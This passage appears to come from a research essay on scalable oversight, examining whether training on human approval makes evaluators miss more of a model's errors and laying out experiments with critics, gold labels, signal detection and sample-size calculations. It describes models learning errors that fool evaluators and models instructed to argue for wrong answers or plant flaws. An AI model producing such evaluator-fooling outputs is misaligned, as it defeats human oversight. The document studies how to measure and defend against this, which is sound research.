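| After AI, more faults missed | 2,000 | 160 | 40 | 2% | 120 |

In the last row, the share of faulty changes has doubled and people notice half as many of them. This could happen at a company where people read less of the code, because they would have less chance of spotting a fault before or after the merge. The last two rows would look the same in the company's records. To tell them apart, someone would have to recheck changes that people had accepted, much as OpenAI did when it ran CriticGPT on training data rated flawless.

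He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble and found that authors did not submit more bug fixes relative to new features after AI-written changes than after other changes. Reviewers also wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on others of similar size, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. So the people who did review AI-written code don't seem to have approved it without scrutiny. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

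The study compares developers before and after they adopted AI tools, not models before and after training on approval, so it doesn't test that training, and even a clear fall in quality could have had other causes. It also measures how many pull requests the AI reviewers covered, not how many bugs they found. By the end, nearly a third of the pull requests had no human review. AI review of those could only have replaced human judgement, which critique assistance is meant to improve.

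### Review in open-source projects

It is unclear whether human review is declining in the same way elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written by people working with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. But in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project reviewed almost everything it merged, whether a person or an AI agent had written it. The second study calculated a rate for each project before combining the rates, so the busiest projects did not dominate the result. This may explain part of the difference, though the two studies also used different samples.

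*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to review those written with AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of pull request, including those with no sign of AI use. Reviewers may be paying less attention to code in general, or the code may have fewer problems. These records lack the gold labels needed to tell which is true.

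## How to measure the trend: experimental designs

Company records can't show how many errors people miss, and no experiment described so far varies both the policy's strength and the help that evaluators get during training. Researchers could vary both by combining methods they have already used separately.

### Policies, critics and checkpoints

The experiment needs at least three starting policies of different strengths, preferably from one family of models so that they differ in little else. Researchers would train copies of each policy on four different rewards:

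1. a reward model that imitates evaluators who work alone
2. a reward model that imitates evaluators who see comments from a fixed critic
3. a reward model that imitates evaluators who see comments from a critic that trains alongside the policy
4. the gold labels themselves, as a control

Each critic would start from the same model as its policy. An extra run could pair the strongest policy with the weakest critic to measure how much it matters that developers build the critic from the newest model.

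Because a co-trained critic keeps changing, researchers have to collect new human verdicts during the run to keep the reward model up to date. They should collect new verdicts just as often for the unassisted and fixed-critic rewards. Otherwise, the co-trained critic might seem to help only because its reward model had fresher labels.

Researchers would save each policy before training and at several checkpoints during training. They should compare checkpoints at the same KL divergence from the starting policy rather than after the same number of steps, because learning rates may differ between arms, as they did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

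Regardless of how the policy was trained, some people would then judge each checkpoint's outputs with critiques and others without. This would separate the effect of using a critic during training from the effect of using one in the final check, since the two effects differed in the four-category example.

An evaluator who has seen critiques may learn what to look for, so each evaluator should work either always with critiques or always without them. Every evaluator should judge outputs from all the checkpoints, without knowing which checkpoint each output came from. An evaluator's strictness then affects judgments of outputs from before and after training alike, so it largely cancels out when researchers compare the two.

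Every evaluator should also see the same proportion of wrong outputs. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that more accurate models make errors rarer, and that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. Evaluators might therefore miss a larger share of a strong policy's errors just because those errors are rare. This is a danger for deployed systems, so it should be tested separately, with each policy making errors at its natural rate.

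### Checking for missing information

The policy, the reward model and the evaluator all need enough information to tell right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, the experiment mostly measures the effect of missing context, as the disputed reading experiment may have done. Before training, researchers should save the exact text each one receives and ask an untimed expert or a strong model to answer from that text alone.

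Researchers should also check that correct solutions fit within the output limit, because the policy can't produce one that doesn't, even if the problem description is complete. Chandna and colleagues measured how many of the sample programs supplied with each problem would have fit within the policy's limit of 384 tokens.

The policy trained on gold labels provides another check. If this policy doesn't improve, the task may be too hard or the set-up may be faulty. In that case, a policy's failure to improve under human approval is only weak evidence that approval is a poor training signal.

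### Where the gold labels come from

A full test suite checks every output automatically, which makes it the cheapest source of gold labels. But test suites exist only for tasks such as programming, and they can pass faulty programs or fail correct ones. Experts with no time limit can judge a wider range of outputs and explain what is wrong with them, but they are slow and expensive and may miss the same errors as the evaluators.

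Even rare mistakes in the gold labels can create a false trend. Suppose the labels mark 2% of correct outputs as wrong, and evaluators accept 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. If a weak policy gets 60 of 100 outputs wrong, the measured false-acceptance rate is 31%, close to the true 30%. If a strong policy gets only 10 wrong, the labels also mark an average of 1.8 correct outputs as wrong, and the measured rate is 39%. The strong policy's errors would seem more convincing even though evaluators catch them just as often. Researchers should therefore have experts recheck a random sample of the outputs labelled wrong, especially those from the strongest policies.

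Some tasks have no test suite, and experts are too scarce to supervise all the training. In 2021, Cotra proposed a way to study such tasks, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model with whatever AI assistance the researchers want to test. The experts give no help and only check the result at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes measuring the method's effect by the gap between the model's performance under non-expert and expert supervision.

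In a study of false acceptance, the non-experts would be the evaluators and the experts would supply the gold labels. The experts would have to be more capable than the strongest policy, and the non-experts less capable than the weakest, which limits the range of policy capability the study can cover.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot and another 100 without. The researchers didn't train the chatbot, and they used existing answer keys instead of experts.

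| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Chatbot, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |

These results come from only four people per task. The researchers hired five for each but excluded one who, without help, scored far above the others and beat the chatbot, because that person didn't qualify as a non-expert. They also told participants the right answer after each question. They acknowledge that this removes a major difficulty, since people supervising a model in practice don't find out which of their judgments were wrong.

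In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to get the exam questions right. They suspect that participants often answered what they knew themselves and trusted the chatbot on the rest. A rough calculation supports this. If people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options otherwise, they score 57% alone. If, instead of guessing, they copy the answers of a chatbot that is right 57% of the time, they score about 76%, almost exactly what the participants achieved, without catching any of the chatbot's errors. The same calculation gives only 72% for the reading questions, so participants probably got more from those conversations than answers to copy.

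An evaluator's overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. Researchers should report verdicts on wrong outputs separately and compare the results with those from simply trusting the model.

### Planted, deliberate and natural errors

Researchers can plant as many errors as they need. They can also use deliberately misleading outputs, written by people or by models told to deceive, to test how evaluators handle deception. But the question is about errors that ordinary training produces, and results for other kinds of errors may not apply to these, as Wen and colleagues found with their probe.

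The type of error can affect evaluators' accuracy as much as the type of assistance they get. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people had to choose the legal provision that online content violated, and an AI sometimes suggested the wrong one. Their odds of choosing correctly were about ten times higher when the wrong suggestion was far off than when it was a near miss. Replacing one style of AI assistance with another changed the odds by about the same factor. If training replaced far-off errors with near misses, it could therefore cancel out the benefit of a very effective form of assistance.

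The main result should therefore come from natural errors. Planted errors are still useful for checking whether evaluators stay just as careful over weeks of work, because researchers can hide comparable ones in every batch.

Researchers should also record people's final verdicts, not just whether they noticed a problem. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts would catch errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases where the AI was right. A reward model trained on their ratings would learn little from the errors they noticed.

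### When only the hard errors are left

A stronger policy usually stops making simple mistakes first, which can raise the false-acceptance rate without any learned deception. Suppose evaluators accept 20% of simple mistakes and 60% of deeper ones. In 100 outputs, a weak policy makes 40 simple mistakes and 20 deeper ones, and a strong policy makes 10 simple mistakes and 15 deeper ones. Evaluators accept 20 of the weak policy's 60 mistakes (33%) and 11 of the strong policy's 25 (44%), even though neither kind of mistake has become more common or harder to catch.

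One remedy is to match difficulty by using only questions that all the policies get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did with two policies. Few such questions remain when the policies differ greatly in strength. If the strongest policy gets 20% of questions wrong, researchers need at least 3,725 questions to find 745 that every policy gets wrong. Two policies can also fail on the same question in different ways, so this method doesn't match the errors themselves.

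Researchers can instead match the errors. Experts who don't know which policy wrote an output would classify its error by type and severity, and researchers would compare acceptance rates within each class. In the example, they would find no change. But matching can hide part of the effect. If training on approval teaches a policy to make deep mistakes instead of slips, a comparison within each class misses that shift, so researchers should also report the unmatched rate.

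A policy trained on gold labels is a better control because, like the approval-trained policy, it loses its easy mistakes as it improves. Researchers can therefore compare the two policies at the same accuracy. If evaluators accept more of the approval-trained policy's errors, the difference probably comes from the reward.

For a fair comparison, researchers should also reward the control for arguing well when it is right, which Wen and colleagues didn't do for the reading questions. The control will become more accurate than the approval-trained policy ever does, so researchers need to save enough checkpoints of the control to find one that matches the policy's accuracy.

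### Worse judgement or a more lenient evaluator

False acceptance can rise because evaluators find it harder to tell right outputs from wrong ones, or because they accept more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each output gives the evaluator an impression of how sound it is, and that the evaluator accepts the output if this impression exceeds some threshold. It also assumes that the impressions follow two bell curves of equal spread, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones.

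Let H be the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts and F the false-acceptance rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A higher d′ means the evaluator tells the two kinds of output apart better, and a lower c means the evaluator is more lenient. The table shows three ways the false-acceptance rate could rise from 30% to 48%.

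| | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 80% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| After: only more lenient | 48% | 91% | 1.37 | −0.63 |
| After: only worse discrimination | 48% | 64% | 0.42 | −0.16 |
| After: both | 48% | 80% | 0.89 | −0.40 |

A developer could correct greater leniency by telling evaluators to be stricter. Stricter instructions wouldn't restore lost discrimination, because evaluators would also reject more correct outputs. In the programming experiment, evaluators seem to have accepted about the same share of correct programs before and after training, which resembles the last row.

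The same method shows whether a critic improves evaluators' judgement or only makes them more sceptical. In the first of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a chatbot, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who did were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But they also moved less towards its answer in general, and they weren't significantly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They may mostly have become more sceptical, although they weren't clearly less accurate when the chatbot was right.

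*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied signal detection to language models that checked work accompanied by records of how it was done. More detailed records raised the share of correct work that the models rejected by 21 points in the pooled estimate, while their ability to detect errors hardly changed. But the models caught at least 99% of the planted errors throughout, and the material they were given always included the evidence against each error. An experiment on critics needs harder errors, because a critic's help can hardly raise a detection rate that is already near 100%.

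Evaluators' impressions of real outputs may not follow two equally wide bell curves. If evaluators give confidence ratings, as they did in Wen and colleagues' study, researchers can calculate H and F at several thresholds and check whether d′ stays the same.

### Choosing a scale before seeing the results

Suppose training raises the false-acceptance rate from 30% to 48% for evaluators without help and from 15% to 24% for those with it. Whether assistance has slowed the rise depends on how we measure it:

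| Measure | Change without help | Change with help | Does assistance slow the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance, in points | +18 | +9 | Yes, by half |
| False acceptance, as a ratio | × 1.6 | × 1.6 | No |
| Odds of false acceptance | × 2.15 | × 1.79 | Slightly |
| Share of errors caught, as a ratio | × 0.74 | × 0.89 | Yes, by more than half |

All four rows describe the same verdicts. The second and fourth contradict each other, although the share caught is 100% minus the share accepted. A researcher could report the first row to argue that critics keep up, or the second to argue that they don't.

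Researchers therefore have to choose the scale before they see the results, and ideally publish it in advance. For a developer who relies on evaluators, I would choose percentage points, because multiplying them by the share of outputs that are wrong gives the number of extra errors that get through. Ratios are more natural for predicting later rates if the rate tends to grow by a constant factor with each further step of training.

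### How many verdicts the experiment needs

On the scale of points, the effect to detect is 18 − 9 = 9 points. It depends on four measured rates, each with its own sampling error, and the variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p) if the true rate is p. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, the number of wrong outputs in each of the four cells must be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.52 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.09² ≈ 745

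The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The experiment needs almost 3,000 wrong outputs in total, each with one independent verdict. Detecting the 18-point rise among evaluators without help takes only about 111 wrong outputs per cell, close to the number Wen and colleagues had in each setting. With 100 per cell, researchers would detect the 9-point difference less than one time in five. A study can thus be large enough to show that training makes evaluators miss more errors but far too small to show whether a critic slows the effect.

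The required sample size also depends on the choice of scale. On the odds scale, the difference between the two changes is much smaller relative to its sampling error, so the same calculation gives about 5,000 wrong outputs per cell. On the ratio scale, the two changes are equal, so there is no difference to detect.

Verdicts aren't independent, because a careless evaluator may misjudge many outputs, and some questions are hard for everyone. If each evaluator judges m outputs in one cell, and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same person, the number of evaluators needed grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With 50 outputs each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the experiment would need more than 50 evaluators per cell instead of 15. Having everyone judge outputs from before and after training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people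 can differ in how much the trained policy fools them.

The second study by Recchia and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They gave 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and about 20 minutes to research each one. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to check, and they improved slightly less than the others. The difference wasn't significant when the researchers compared one average per person (p = 0.09). A difference of nearly the same size was significant (p = 0.010) when they analysed every answer with a model that let people differ in their overall level but not in how much they improved. The second analysis probably understates the uncertainty, because it treats one person's 48 answers as more independent than they are.

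In the same study, questions varied about three times as much as people did. If this holds elsewhere, researchers should spend their money on more questions rather than more verdicts per question.

Training runs also vary, and adding evaluators doesn't reduce that variation. Suppose the false-acceptance rate after training has a standard deviation of 5 points across otherwise identical runs. With one run per arm, this variation alone gives the 9-point difference an uncertainty of about 7 points, compared with about 3 points from sampling error at 745 verdicts per cell. Four runs per arm would reduce the 7 points to 3.5.

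### A term for capability and assistance

To find out whether critics fall behind as policies improve, researchers can fit a regression to the verdicts on wrong outputs from fully trained policies:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁C + b₂A + b₃(C × A) + evaluator + question + training run

Here p is the probability that the evaluator accepts the wrong output. C is the strength of the starting policy, measured on a separate test and set to 0 for the weakest policy. A is 1 if evaluators had a critic both during training and for the final verdict, and 0 if they had none at either stage. The last three terms allow for lenient evaluators, hard questions and unusual runs. The fixed and co-trained critics each need a separate indicator in place of A.

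| Coefficient | If it is positive | If it is negative |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | Without help, evaluators accept more of a stronger policy's errors | Without help, they accept fewer |
| b₂ | The critic raises false acceptance for the weakest policy | The critic lowers it |
| b₃ | The critic helps less as policies get stronger | The critic helps more |

Suppose evaluators accept 48% of the weakest policy's errors without the critic and 24% with it. For the strongest policy, they accept 60% without the critic and 45% with it. With C set to 1 for the strongest policy, b₁ is 0.49, b₂ is −1.07 and b₃ is 0.47. The critic still helps with the strongest policy, but its effect on this scale is smaller by almost half. If b₃ were zero and b₁ were positive, the critic's effect would stay the same as capability rose, but false acceptance would still increase.

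A positive b₃ doesn't show whether the critic already helped less before training or whether training reduced its benefit. To separate these possibilities, researchers can add the earlier checkpoints and a term for optimization pressure, P, with all its interactions. The coefficient on P × A then shows whether training reduces the critic's benefit for the weakest policy, and the coefficient on C × P × A shows whether that benefit falls faster for stronger policies. If researchers also include verdicts on correct outputs and fit a probit regression, the coefficient for correctness is d′, and its interactions show whether capability or training has changed how well evaluators distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

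The three-way comparison is expensive. If a critic halves the 18-point rise for a weak policy but doesn't reduce it for a strong one, researchers again have to detect a difference of 9 points, but now they calculate it from eight rates instead of four. That takes about 1,500 wrong outputs per cell, or 12,000 in total. With as many correct outputs mixed in, evaluators would have to give 24,000 verdicts. At ten minutes each, that would take about 4,000 hours, compared with 150 for the human study by Wen and colleagues. At $9 per verdict, the highest rate that study paid for judging a program, the fees would come to $216,000, before any allowance for correlated verdicts. Researchers could save money by using people only for the weakest and strongest policies at the start and end of training, and AI judges for everything in between.

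### Recent tests of oversight methods

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) provides a standard test and a software package for comparing methods such as debate. The researchers object to scoring a method by the judge's accuracy, because a judge who always believes a mostly truthful model scores well without catching any errors.

Their alternative is the agent score difference. A model argues once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and the judge estimates each time how likely the answer it defends is to be true. If these estimates are p(right) and p(wrong), the score is:

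log p(right) − log p(wrong)

For estimates of 80% and 60%, it is 0.29. A higher score means that the model gains more from telling the truth.

The score depends on the scale, as the false-acceptance rate does. Suppose p(right) stays at 80%, while p(wrong) rises from 30% to 48% without assistance and from 15% to 24% with it. The score falls by 0.47 in both cases, so assistance seems not to affect the decline. In their experiments, the researchers use a squared-error version, which simplifies to 2 × (p(right) − p(wrong)). This version falls by 0.36 without assistance and by 0.18 with it, so assistance seems to halve the decline.

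In a demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems, debate did better than every other method tested. The stand-in for RLHF, in which the judge reads a single argument, did no better than a judge who read no argument at all. But GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, and the models argued for wrong answers because the researchers told them to. The test measures whether a method rewards current models for telling the truth, not what a model would learn from being rewarded thousands of times.

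The table compares this benchmark and several other experiments with the design above.

| Study | Who judges | Source of the errors | Policy strengths compared | Trains the policy on the verdicts | Varies assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | People | The model's own | One | No | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues | People | The model's own | One per task | Yes, through an imitation | No |
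| Recchia and colleagues, second study | People | The model's own | One | No | Yes |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | One AI model | Models told to argue for wrong answers | Several | No | Yes |
| Engels and colleagues, code game | AI models | Models told to plant flaws | Many | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | AI models | The model's own | One | Yes | Yes |

Finding suitable questions may be as hard as paying the evaluators. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that many candidate datasets left too little room for improvement, lacked reliable reference answers, or had people and models answer in different formats. It also recommends testing assistance on answers the model is confident about but gets wrong. Many systems send people only the answers the model is unsure about, so nobody would review these errors.

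The easiest useful step would be to add human judges to an experiment like Kenton and colleagues', since nobody would have to train another model. People could judge saved solutions from the start and end of training, with and without critiques, and researchers could check their verdicts against the known answers. This would show whether the errors that fooled the AI judge also fool people, but not what a policy would learn from people's verdicts.
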